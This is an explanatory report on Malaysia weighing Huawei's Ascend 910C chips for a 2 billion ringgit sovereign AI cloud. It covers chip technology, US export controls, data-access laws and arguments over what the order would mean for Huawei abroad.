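# What Malaysian adoption of Huawei AI chips would mean for Huawei's overseas Ascend business

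## Huawei's AI chips, national AI computing and export controls

Huawei Technologies, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and computer hardware, has sold AI chips under the name Ascend since 2018, nearly all of them inside China. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was evaluating one of them, the Ascend 910C, for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) national AI project. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) described the project as a plan to keep national data under domestic control. As of early December 2026 Malaysia had not announced a decision. An order would matter to Huawei, which has so little Ascend business abroad, and to the US government, which has warned that using the 910C may break American export rules.

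### What an AI chip does

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training or running AI models. A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, and nearly all the work is multiplying and adding those numbers. An ordinary processor does only a handful of these calculations at a time, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processors, or GPUs, made by the American company Nvidia.

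To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text or other data through it and adjusts its weights slightly after each batch. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips working together. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions, during which its weights don't change. A government that wants an assistant for its civil servants can use a model that someone else has trained, and then it needs chips only for inference.

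Inference has two stages, which make different demands on a chip. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the user's whole question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes, a chip that reads memory at 1.6 terabytes a second needs a sixteenth of a second to read them, so it can give a single user at most 16 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic. Doubling the memory speed doubles that limit. Operators reduce the problem, but don't eliminate it, by having the chip produce tokens for many users each time it reads the weights.

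This is why high-bandwidth memory (HBM) matters. Manufacturers stack memory dies and place the stack right beside the logic die, which does the arithmetic, connecting the two with thousands of tiny wires. HBM is hard to make, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, considers it the main limit on how many chips Huawei can produce.

Links between chips matter too. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so operators split the work across many, and a chip sits idle while it waits for another's results. Nvidia links 72 of its GPUs into one closely connected unit. Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD links up to 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, and the cloud service Huawei has built on it is called CloudMatrix 384. Huawei aims to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and Epoch AI thinks this is Huawei's strongest area of competition. The extra chips and links also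 use more power and floor space, and add more parts that can fail.

Programmers use AI chips through a software layer that turns a model's operations into instructions for the hardware. Nvidia's layer is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN, which dates from 2018. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip arm HiSilicon, acknowledged in September 2026 that Ascend's first obstacle had been software rather than hardware, since a whole academic field had developed using CUDA. He also said that new programming languages had since closed most of the gap, according to a transcript on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). Liao has a commercial interest in that claim, and Epoch AI still puts CANN years behind. It also notes that Chinese AI labs still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. A foreign buyer with programs written for CUDA would have to rework some of them.

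### The Ascend line and its makers

Huawei launched the Ascend 310 in 2018 and a much larger chip, the Ascend 910, in 2019, just as American sanctions hit its supply chain. Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, later recalled that Huawei had so few 910s that it didn't dare sell them to internet companies. He said they went only to "key national industries and public services" (quoted in Sun, 2025).

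The 910B came next, followed by the 910C, which combines two large logic dies and 128 gigabytes of memory in one unit. The 910C became widely known in 2025, when Huawei launched the 384-chip system. In a keynote that September, Xu said the company had installed more than 300 of these systems for over 20 customers (Xu, 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). A year later, he said Huawei had shipped more than 1,000.

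The chip that Malaysia is weighing is already a generation behind Huawei's current 950 series, which comes in two versions built around the same logic die. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and planned its release for early 2026. The 950DT is for decode and training, and its memory runs at 4 terabytes a second, against 1.6 for the 950PR. In September 2026 Xu said that systems using the 950DT were still in testing and that large-scale supply would begin around the turn of the year. The 960 should follow in late 2027 and the 970 a year after that.

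Huawei designs these chips but relies on other companies to manufacture the logic dies. It could use TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that also makes Nvidia's, for the early ones. In 2020, US sanctions barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei (Caixin Global, *Huawei’s Bold AI Bet Aims to Fill Nvidia’s Void in China*, 2025). Yet a teardown of the 910C found TSMC logic dies, along with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Epoch AI, Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both in 2024 and 2025.

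Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, and Huawei is moving to Chinese suppliers. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is expected to make far more of the 950 series. Export controls keep SMIC from getting the most advanced chipmaking machines, so it can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC. For memory, Huawei increasingly depends on CXMT, a Chinese company that has only begun to make HBM in quantity. Huawei describes the memory in the 950PR as its own low-cost HBM. Epoch AI doubts that it is HBM at all, because the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies in a purported photograph of the chip.

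### Why so few have left China

The most obvious reason is a shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, but Chinese customers want more than that. The AI company DeepSeek alone plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

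American policy has added to demand for Huawei's chips in China. Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before export controls shut it out, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang. President Trump later agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there, but by then Beijing was steering buyers towards domestic chips, as the Associated Press reported in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Beijing reportedly told Chinese technology companies to limit Nvidia chips mostly to their overseas operations, while US regulators insisted that Chinese buyers use them only in China. Under these conflicting rules, shipments got stuck in customs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Xu now says that Ascend has overtaken Nvidia in China, based on Huawei's own figures.

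Xu told reporters in September 2026 that Huawei couldn't meet demand even in China and had no plan for a full international push. He said a few countries wanted the chips badly, and that Huawei was running tests there and supplying small quantities. When asked about Malaysia, he said Chinese customers with urgent needs come first. Outside China, Huawei supplies only a very few customers who want an alternative to the usual suppliers or can't get one.

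The Straits Times describes Huawei as leading a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese AI technology, and names Malaysia and Egypt as markets the company is exploring. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei's cloud business opened its Ascend 950 computing service to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, two months after the launch in China. Customers of that service rent time on Huawei's machines rather than buying chips, which is a large difference for a government that wants control over its own computing.

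### What governments mean by sovereign AI

Sovereign AI loosely means AI computing, data or models that a state keeps under its own control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* reports that governments are investing heavily in it because they fear depending too much on foreign AI providers, and that companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI now sell products to meet the demand. Most countries start with very little AI computing. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers found AI accelerators in the public cloud centres of only 33 countries, 24 of which had equipment fit for training.

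How much control a state has depends on which of four things it controls. The first is where the data is stored. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) traces some of the earliest ideas of digital sovereignty to the control of data flows within and between territories. A state can get this level of control by requiring a data centre within its borders, and this is the kind of control the Malaysian project's stated aim describes.

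Whoever runs the centre holds the passwords, decides who gets computing time and can switch the machines off. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* explains that the European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter European ownership requirements for more sensitive work.

The operator's nationality also affects which country's law applies. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data from service providers under US jurisdiction, even when the providers store it abroad. If a Malaysian ministry rents computing from an American company, a US court could therefore order the company to hand over the ministry's data, even if the data is stored in Malaysia. China has comparable laws for its own companies, so a Huawei-run cloud would raise the same concern about access by the Chinese government.

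*人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), a paper from the University of Oxford and Aalto University, treats the chip vendor's nationality as a separate level of sovereignty, alongside the location of the computing and the nationality of the data centre's owner. A Malaysian company could run a centre in Malaysia full of Nvidia chips, and the chips alone wouldn't bring it under the CLOUD Act, which applies to service providers. But the centre would still depend on a supply of spare parts, software updates and next-generation chips, all of which the supplier's government may be able to cut off. Buying from Huawei instead shifts that dependence from the United States to China. A state that bought from both would depend less on either. Xu makes a similar case for Ascend, saying that customers choose it for geopolitical reasons and to have more than one supplier, even though it may lag some competitors.

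### Export controls

Governments cut off supply mainly through export controls, which forbid or require a license for the sale, transfer or use of certain goods abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules for AI chips.

The older of Washington's two concerns is keeping American chips out of China. Lim (2025) reports in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips* that the Biden administration imposed the first of these export controls in 2022 and tightened them several times because companies kept designing weaker chips that complied with the earlier limits. Third countries matter because traders can buy Nvidia chips there and ship them on to China. By May 2025, American officials had identified Malaysia as a particular concern for such shipments.

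The newer concern is the spread of Chinese chips. David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that the United States had limited time to establish its hardware in Southeast Asia and the Middle East before Huawei caught up, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power*. Fear of smuggling is a reason to limit how many Nvidia chips a country like Malaysia can buy, but fear of Huawei is a reason to sell it as many as it wants. In May 2025 BIS addressed both concerns, issuing advice on stopping the diversion of advanced chips to China and a warning about the use of Huawei's chips, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's bulletin *Trade Compliance Flash*.

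American export controls can apply to a sale by a Chinese company to a Malaysian one because they cover more than goods leaving the United States. They also apply to those goods after export and to products made abroad with American technology. If a factory in Taiwan makes a chip with American equipment or software, Washington claims a say in where that chip goes. This is how it could stop TSMC from supplying Huawei, even though both companies are foreign.

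In its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that Huawei's advanced Ascend chips were probably developed or produced in breach of US export controls, and that anyone who uses them therefore risks a breach too. General Prohibition 10 bars dealing in an item while knowing that an export violation has occurred, or will occur, in connection with it. The first version of the warning covered use of the chips "anywhere in the world", but BIS soon removed those words during a dispute with Beijing. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* nonetheless reads the guidance as, in effect, banning anyone, inside or outside the United States, from using, selling, financing or servicing the Ascend 910C.

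## What Malaysia is considering

A week after BIS issued that warning, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would use Ascend chips on a national scale. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day. Nearly everything known about Huawei's part in the later 2 billion ringgit project comes from anonymous sources.

### The announcement of May 2025

On 19 May 2025, Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, launched what she called the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure. It began with a cloud service run by Skyvast, a private Malaysian company. Teo said the service ran on eight Huawei Ascend chips and offered a DeepSeek language model, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*. She presented the project as a way to depend less on foreign technology. Domino Theory quoted her as saying that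 without decisive action, Malaysians risked becoming "perpetual consumers of technologies defined by others".

Eight chips are enough for a demonstration, but Teo also promised 3,000 units by 2026, and accounts differ on what a unit was. Bloomberg's report at the time, as printed in the Taipei Times, drew on her prepared remarks and described 3,000 units of Huawei's "primary AI offering". Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* called them servers. In September 2026, Bloomberg called them chips. A standard Ascend server holds eight chips, so 3,000 servers would contain 24,000. Elsewhere in the speech, Teo referred to "Ascend GPU-powered AI servers", which suggests the larger number, but her office withdrew the remarks without clarifying whether she meant servers or chips.

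Sacks, the White House adviser, quickly responded to the announcement on X, writing that "the full Chinese stack is here" and that the administration was scrapping Biden-era limits on chip sales to Malaysia "just in time". On Tuesday Teo's office told Bloomberg that it was retracting her remarks about Huawei, but gave no reason. Bloomberg later reported that American officials had berated Malaysia in private, and that some of them saw the quick retreat as evidence that the BIS warning worked as a deterrent. The timing fits that explanation, but the claim comes from officials who had an interest in the policy's success.

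On Wednesday the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry said that the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated the Skyvast project. The ministry said that any such initiative would first need legal, operational and reputational checks, TechNode Global reported. It promised to comply fully with "all applicable export control laws" and reaffirmed Malaysia's "sovereign right" to make policy in its own interest. The ministry did not rule out Huawei for other projects, which was consistent with Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's position. He had repeatedly offered Malaysia as "neutral territory" to both Western and Chinese chip companies, according to Fortune (2025).

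Huawei said that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none. But a month earlier, its Malaysian arm had signed a memorandum of understanding with Skyvast to promote a "sovereign AI cloud" built on Ascend chips and Huawei's servers, software and networking equipment. Such a memorandum usually commits nobody to buy anything, so it doesn't contradict the denial. The eight chips are harder to explain, and none of the parties has publicly said where they came from. Huawei may have lent them, Skyvast may have got them from another seller, or Teo's speech may have been wrong.

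### The 2 billion ringgit project

The government has openly committed itself to the national AI project, which is separate from Skyvast's. Anwar, who is also finance minister, announced a sovereign AI cloud in his budget speech on 10 October 2025. He said the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), the communications regulator, would build it with an investment of 2 billion ringgit (Chee, 2025, *Budget 2026*). MCMC answers to the communications ministry, where Teo was deputy minister.

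The budget summary from Malaysia's Ministry of Finance confirms both the sum and MCMC's leading role. The cloud would take about 0.4 per cent of the 470 billion ringgit budget, the same amount as a 3,190-kilometre submarine cable to Sabah and Sarawak. That is still a large sum for Malaysian AI policy, as the National AI Office, which coordinates that policy, received 18 million ringgit.

The summary doesn't divide the 2 billion ringgit between chips, buildings, electricity and staff, say over how many years MCMC will spend it, or name a chip supplier. The ministry also welcomes a $2.2 billion investment by Microsoft and a $2 billion data centre from Google on the page where the cloud first appears. The government was planning a cloud under its own control while still seeking investment from the American companies whose clouds it would partly replace.

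Officials and commentators have described the cloud's purpose in several ways:

- Gobind Singh Deo, the digital minister, said it would lay the foundation for secure national AI infrastructure, as The Sun reported.
- Anwar told a council on the digital economy that it would support government services and reduce reliance on foreign platforms, according to TechNave's *Malaysia will launch a sovereign AI cloud for stronger national digital capabilities*.
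- The think tank ISIS Malaysia (2025) expected it to let Malaysians train, store and run AI models at home, under Malaysian law.
- A column, The Star's *Artificial Intelligence Malaysia (AIM)* (2026), made it the core of a national programme that could affect schools, health care and local businesses.

These uses need very different amounts of computing. Storing government records takes few if any AI chips, an assistant for civil servants takes more, and training a large Malaysian model would take the most. None of these descriptions includes how much of each the cloud would do, so they aren't enough to work out how many chips Malaysia needs.

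The data would probably be sensitive. On 2 July 2026 Anwar told a conference in Kuala Lumpur that Malaysia must set up a sovereign cloud for "critical security and personal data", according to Bernama's *Malaysia Needs Sovereign Cloud To Safeguard Critical Security And Personal Data* (2026). He gave the CLOUD Act as a reason, but accepted that there were limits to how well an open country could protect its data, and said that Malaysia still welcomed investment from the United States, China and Germany. He said "sovereign cloud" rather than "sovereign AI cloud", but he was probably describing the same project or an overlapping one. Bloomberg goes further and reports that the data would include military and intelligence material.

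A week after that speech, MCMC and the National Cyber Security Agency signed a memorandum of understanding with IBM on sovereign AI and quantum computing (IBM, 2026). IBM is an American company subject to the CLOUD Act. So two months before the Huawei report, MCMC, which regulates the cloud, was still willing to work with an American supplier on sovereign AI, regardless of Anwar's view of American law.

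### Telekom Malaysia's part

Telekom Malaysia (TM), a state-linked telecoms company, welcomed the plan for the cloud the day after the budget speech, according to The Vibes' *TM applauds Govt's commitment to digital infrastructure and economic reform* (2025). In a July 2026 presentation at an AI event for the public sector, TM (2026) described itself as a technology company that could supply connections, data centres, cloud computing and applications "within a sovereign framework".

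Bloomberg's sources say the government has since chosen TM as the project's key operator after a public tender. That may well be right, since TM was an obvious candidate, but neither the government nor TM appears to have announced the award, and TM didn't answer Bloomberg's request for comment. The terms are therefore unknown, including whether TM can choose the chips itself or must use those the government selects.

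TM has a partnership with Huawei and uses Huawei technology in its cloud, but it rents out AI computing on Nvidia GPUs in its own Malaysian data centres, as TechNode Global reported when the service launched. Ascend chips might fit easily into TM's cloud because it already runs partly on Huawei equipment. However, TM's staff and customers have been using Nvidia's chips and CUDA for AI. TM could also run both kinds of chip, though it would have to maintain two sets of software.

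### The report of September 2026

Bloomberg reported on 7 September 2026 that Malaysia was "leaning toward" Huawei's chips and "seriously evaluating" them as the project's backbone. Deccan Chronicle ran the story in full as *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*. Bloomberg's sources specified the 910C rather than the newer 950 series, but didn't know how many Malaysia would buy.

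The story said a purchase by Malaysia would be "the first known instance" of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI accelerators over American ones. That doesn't rule out earlier purchases that were never made public, or purchases by governments that had no American offer to turn down. The claim also depends on Malaysia going ahead.

One person familiar with conversations in Anwar's administration said that the government regarded the choice as purely commercial. Price and delivery may well matter, but they seem unlikely to be the only considerations. Anwar has publicly justified the project by the need to keep data away from American courts, and the officials due to discuss it in Washington came from the national security council. Calling the decision commercial also lets Malaysia buy from Huawei without seeming to take China's side.

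The sources said that Washington's objections were partly about security, and that American officials had told Malaysia they didn't want Huawei hardware handling intelligence material, including information foreign governments had shared with Malaysia. This objection goes beyond the BIS warning, which concerns how Huawei got the chips made. Malaysia could in theory meet it by keeping intelligence material off Huawei's machines, but that wouldn't solve the export-control problem. The State Department warned on the record that authoritarian governments could manipulate or control "untrusted suppliers", but didn't name China or Huawei. Officials from Malaysia's national security council were to travel to Washington later in September to discuss the matter.

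The other objection, from some members of Trump's team, was that American companies hadn't had enough chance to compete, even though TM had won a public tender. The tender could have left them little chance if it was for an operator, because Nvidia sells chips and doesn't run government clouds, so it would have had no reason to bid. TM and the government would have settled the choice of chip afterwards with whichever suppliers they approached. This fits Bloomberg's report, whose sources said that Anwar's government was discussing another tender that would let "the likes of Nvidia" compete more directly. *Malaysia Reportedly Eyeing Huawei Chips for RM2 Billion Sovereign AI Push* (Kannan, 2026), a Malaysian summary of the story, also named AMD, the second-largest American maker of AI chips. Neither version says whether the new tender would reopen TM's award or only settle which chips TM installs.

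A second tender could be a real contest, and TNW's *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* says Nvidia might win it. Malaysia could also hold one to answer the American complaint before choosing Huawei anyway. The specifications would give some indication of which. A requirement for the fastest available chips would favour Nvidia, while a rule against suppliers subject to the CLOUD Act might not exclude it, because Nvidia would only be selling the chips.

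Other outlets picked up the story within days but added little evidence. Wang and Kannan summarised Bloomberg's reporting, and TNW said it hadn't verified the story. All of them rely on the same unnamed people. TNW argues that the episode differs from May 2025 because this time the government "is not distancing itself". But the government had not confirmed the story either, and the Prime Minister's Office, the digital ministry and Huawei had not answered Bloomberg's questions. Silence is different from a retraction within a day, and may mean that officials want to keep the option open, but it may equally mean that they hadn't yet agreed on an answer.

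Xu's answer to reporters later that month, that Chinese customers came first, neither confirmed nor denied that Huawei was negotiating a sale.

### Where the matter stood in early December

Malaysia had not announced a supplier by early December 2026. It is less clear what happened to the plans reported in September, including whether the security council officials made their trip and whether anything came of it or of the talk of a second tender. The 2027 budget could have changed the money available, and TM may have told its investors more about its role than it told Bloomberg.

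Conditions for a purchase changed in November, when the United States tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Malaysia publicly sided with the rules. On 18 November it said that data centres in the country must comply with them (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Less than a week later, it urged operators to cut ties with seven companies that Washington had just put on a trade blacklist (Goh, *US AI chip blacklist*, 2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, much of it dependent on American chips.

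The November rules govern who can use American chips, so none of this commits Malaysia to the American position on Ascend. But it would be awkward for the government to tell private operators to follow US chip rules and then fill its own cloud with a chip that BIS says may violate them.

The new controls may also have made it harder for Malaysia to choose Nvidia. Liew (2026), in *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI server shipments to Malaysia*, reported on 27 November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. If the halt lasts, Nvidia would struggle to promise delivery in a second tender, and Huawei could win partly for lack of a rival. The US government has a strong reason to prevent that by approving shipments for the national project, because it wants to keep Huawei out. Otherwise, Malaysia might have to wait whichever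 supplier it chose, since Huawei is also short of chips.

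## What people say a Malaysian order would mean

Some commentators think an order would open foreign markets to Huawei. Others think it would be too small, and too easy to cancel, to matter much. The governments and companies involved mostly argue instead about whether Malaysia has good reasons to buy Chinese chips and whether American policy is pushing it to.

### A government customer in public

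TNW argues most directly that a Malaysian order would be a breakthrough for Huawei. Huawei has bid for work in Egypt and courted buyers across the Middle East and Southeast Asia, but no government has let Huawei name it as a customer for AI chips. Malaysia would be the first, and it would do so while hosting American data centres and under scrutiny from Washington. TNW argues that this precedent would be worth more to Huawei than the 2 billion ringgit. Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) also says progress in Malaysia would boost Beijing's efforts to become a global AI supplier.

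The argument is that Malaysia would become a reference customer, a named buyer whose working installation Huawei could show to other buyers. An official in another country's communications ministry who recommends Huawei over Nvidia today takes a personal risk, because if the system disappoints, colleagues will ask why he passed over the supplier that nearly everyone else uses. After a Malaysian order, he could answer that another government had compared the two and chosen Huawei.

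A Malaysian order would also give the next buyer a better idea of the legal risk. No government has yet tested the BIS warning by openly ignoring it. If Malaysia bought Huawei's chips and kept its trade terms and its access to Nvidia chips, the next buyer would have less reason to fear doing the same.

Once the machines were running, the ministry could ask TM's engineers how often the chips fail, how long it took to move programs from CUDA to CANN, and how quickly spare parts arrive. By then Huawei would probably have a support team in the region, and local contractors would have some experience with its software, so a second installation should be cheaper and quicker than the first.

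Huawei says it has shipped more than 1,000 of its 384-chip systems, but many of its Chinese customers couldn't get Nvidia's best chips or were under pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese ones. An order from a buyer that could have chosen Nvidia is better evidence that Huawei's chips are worth having.

Small shipments to neglected markets helped Huawei become the world's largest seller of telecoms equipment, according to *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target*, a paper by the American technology analysis firm theCUBE Research. The paper describes Huawei's proposal to Egypt, which includes about 2,000 Ascend chips. It estimates their combined capacity at no more than that of a few hundred high-end Nvidia units and concludes that Huawei mainly wants a presence in the country. But Huawei can't yet make enough AI chips to follow up early sales, as it could with telecoms equipment.

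The benefits would also arrive slowly. A signed contract would give other officials some political cover at once, but useful evidence about reliability might take a year or more. By then Huawei would be selling newer chips. Its Egyptian proposal is already for the 950 series. Egyptian officials could learn about Huawei's software and support from a good 910C record, but less about the chip they were being offered. If TM's machines broke down or sat idle, Nvidia's salespeople could cite Malaysia as a reason not to buy from Huawei.

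### A small order that Malaysia could still drop

The sceptical arguments come from people who were discussing different questions. Domino Theory's *Malaysia’s Retraction of Support for Huawei-Powered Sovereign AI Project* called the 3,000 Huawei chips in the May 2025 plan "a modest number compared to American investments in the region". Oracle plans to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, more than ten times the entire budget of the national AI project. That investment includes a computing cluster that can hold up to 131,000 Nvidia GPUs.

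The argument about scarcity comes from Huawei itself. Xu said that Chinese customers come first and that the company plans no full international push, which is hard to reconcile with a breakthrough abroad.

Neither point refutes the argument about reference customers, since a small installation can serve as a reference. But a successful project in Malaysia would attract more customers than Huawei could supply, at least until its Chinese suppliers increase production. Huawei might still think it worth committing a few thousand chips to keep a place in the market until then.

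The claim that Malaysia could easily reverse an order rests mostly on its retreat in May 2025, which took a day. But withdrawing a speech is much easier than removing machines that TM has installed and programmed. theCUBE Research calls an Ascend purchase a one-way commitment because the BIS guidance makes the barrier to switching legal rather than commercial. That seems overstated, since a warning against using the chips is a reason to stop using them. The guidance would, however, make the chips hard to resell, because a sale could itself break the American rules. Malaysia could easily reverse an order before delivery, but after that it would probably have to write off the cost of the chips.

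### Washington's objections

A State Department spokesperson told Bloomberg that "untrusted suppliers can be manipulated, disrupted or controlled by authoritarian regimes" willing to use economic coercion, according to the text Deccan Chronicle printed. In making the American security case, the spokesperson also said these suppliers threatened critical infrastructure, privacy, intellectual property and national security.

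This argument doesn't depend on proof that Huawei has ever misused a customer's data. A government cloud runs for years, and its operator keeps installing Huawei's software updates and replacement parts, so the buyer has to trust how Huawei will behave later, including under pressure from the Chinese government. Malaysia would also be taking a risk on behalf of countries that share intelligence with it, which have no say in the tender.

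Washington also objects, in the BIS guidance, that the purchase may be illegal. The evidence that Huawei broke export controls to get its chips made is fairly strong. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the controls, and could use them in both the 910B and the 910C. This doesn't establish whether the United States would punish a foreign government for buying chips that contain them.

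The American government also wants to sell American chips. Trump's officials want to keep China from dominating AI data centres the way it dominated telecoms, and they are working on packages of American hardware and software for developing countries, possibly with government financing. This commercial motive gives Malaysia a reason to discount the security warning, though the warning could still be true.

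theCUBE Research, which is highly critical of Huawei, doesn't accept that American technology makes a country sovereign either. It points to the CLOUD Act and to export licences that Washington can revoke. Its case for buying American is that a customer can read the American rules, negotiate over them and challenge them in court, while Beijing's demands on Huawei would appear in no contract. This is a better argument than the State Department's, because it compares the two suppliers instead of warning about one. Its author's company does sell assessments of exactly these risks.

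### Keeping state data out of foreign reach

Malaysian ministers were arguing for a sovereign cloud well before anyone reported that Huawei might supply it. The Star's *‘Cloud policy must serve national interests’* (2025) reported that the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, was considering a sovereign cloud policy and thought the CLOUD Act made one crucial. When Anwar opened a Huawei AI laboratory in Kuala Lumpur in April 2026, he said technology could come from anywhere but "the rules will be made in Malaysia", according to Malay Mail's *‘The rules will be made in Malaysia’*.

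*Owning the future* (ISIS Malaysia, 2025) argues that the US government can use sanctions or export controls to influence whom American cloud companies serve. As an example, it cites reports that American technology firms reconsidered their services to the International Criminal Court after Washington threatened sanctions. The paper uses "sovereignty" to mean that Malaysia keeps a choice of suppliers and can hold them to account, not that it makes everything itself. This argument is not a recommendation of Huawei, and it was written almost a year before Bloomberg's report.

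If the decision is as commercial as Malaysia reportedly considers it, price also matters. Semafor reports "steep discounts" from Huawei at a time when a global memory shortage is making computing expensive, but doesn't give their size. TNW says the reason is "data, not price". Both could be partly right. Huawei's recent price rise for the 950DT in China doesn't show what it would charge abroad for an older chip, especially if it wanted the customer for other reasons.

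Cheap financing could be part of the offer too. theCUBE Research cites a Wall Street Journal report that state support for Huawei included more than $30 billion in credit lines from Chinese state banks to Huawei's customers. Analysts said the support let Huawei undercut rivals by about 30 per cent. Huawei disputes the newspaper's total for state support, and nobody has reported a loan like this for the Malaysian project. Such a loan could give Malaysia a commercial reason to choose Huawei and also serve China's strategic aims.

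### Does the CLOUD Act favour a Huawei chip?

Malaysian leaders make the data argument more often in public than any other, but it is a weaker case for Huawei than it first appears. Anwar said in July 2026 that the CLOUD Act gave American companies a right to "penetrate and get all the data" from countries where they invest, Bernama reported. The Act is narrower, letting American authorities use legal process, such as a warrant, to demand particular data from a company that already holds it.

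The central provision, the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires providers of electronic communication or remote computing services to hand over data within their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. The 2010 edition of the U.S. Code, which predates the CLOUD Act, treats remote computing as storage or processing that a company provides for its customers.

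SAYS's *Malaysia Could Become First Country To Choose HUAWEI AI Chips*, a Malaysian account of the plan, suggests that storing data in Malaysia would help keep it beyond the Act's reach. Location alone wouldn't do that, because the Act's reach depends on whether the provider has control of the data, as *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) explains.

A Malaysian ministry that rents computing from Microsoft is exposed to the CLOUD Act. A ministry that uses a TM data centre full of Nvidia chips isn't exposed through Nvidia, because Nvidia holds none of its data. TM itself would be subject to an American order only if it did enough business in the United States to come under a US court's jurisdiction. Using Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's wouldn't change TM's position under the Act.

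The Act is therefore a good reason to choose TM over an American cloud company, but it gives Malaysia no reason to prefer a Huawei chip to an Nvidia one. TM already offers an Nvidia service, so Malaysia can use a local provider without choosing Huawei chips. Domino Theory raised a similar objection in 2025. It questioned how Skyvast's project with Huawei was any more sovereign than Nvidia's $4.3 billion partnership with YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, since both used foreign hardware and a local partner. Anwar had said that the Nvidia investment would "spearhead the development of Sovereign Cloud".

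The Act doesn't define "control", so a court might decide that an American company controlled the data if it managed TM's software remotely or held TM's encryption keys. TM could avoid this without changing the chips, by keeping the keys and administering the system itself.

A better argument for Huawei is that it would give Malaysia a second supplier. ISIS Malaysia worries that countries without their own computing capacity will be locked out as export controls tighten. But Huawei would only partly protect Malaysia against that, because it is short of chips and buying from it could trigger the American restrictions Malaysia wants to avoid.

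Geist (2026) argues that the United States uses the CLOUD Act to claim access to data wherever it is, and trade policy to pressure countries that try to move their data out of reach. If so, Washington could welcome a Malaysian order for Nvidia chips and still object to a policy of keeping government data off American clouds.

### Could Huawei or Beijing reach the data?

The same test applies to China, whose 2017 National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work, not only those that store data for customers. If Huawei sold chips to TM and had no further access, it would have no Malaysian data to give Beijing. But the Chinese government could in principle order it to create a way in, for instance through a software update. A supplier's nationality therefore matters more under the Chinese law than under the CLOUD Act. American intelligence agencies could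 in principle tamper with American hardware too, but the CLOUD Act wouldn't authorise it.

There is some evidence of trouble with Huawei equipment in government hands, though none of it concerns AI chips. theCUBE Research cites two cases:

- In 2018 Le Monde reported that the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which Huawei had equipped, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. All the parties denied it, and nobody has publicly confirmed how the transfers worked.
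- The Wall Street Journal found that Huawei technicians had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia intercept encrypted messages and track political opponents. It found no evidence that Beijing or Huawei's leadership was directly involved.

The African cases mainly show the risk of giving engineers privileged access, and in Uganda and Zambia those engineers were serving the host government. A chip can't send data out unless something connects it to an outside network, so network equipment, remote maintenance and software updates are more likely weak points than the chip itself. Huawei would probably supply several of these, because its 384-chip system comes with its own servers, links and software. TM also already uses Huawei technology in its cloud, so choosing Nvidia chips wouldn't by itself remove Huawei from that cloud.

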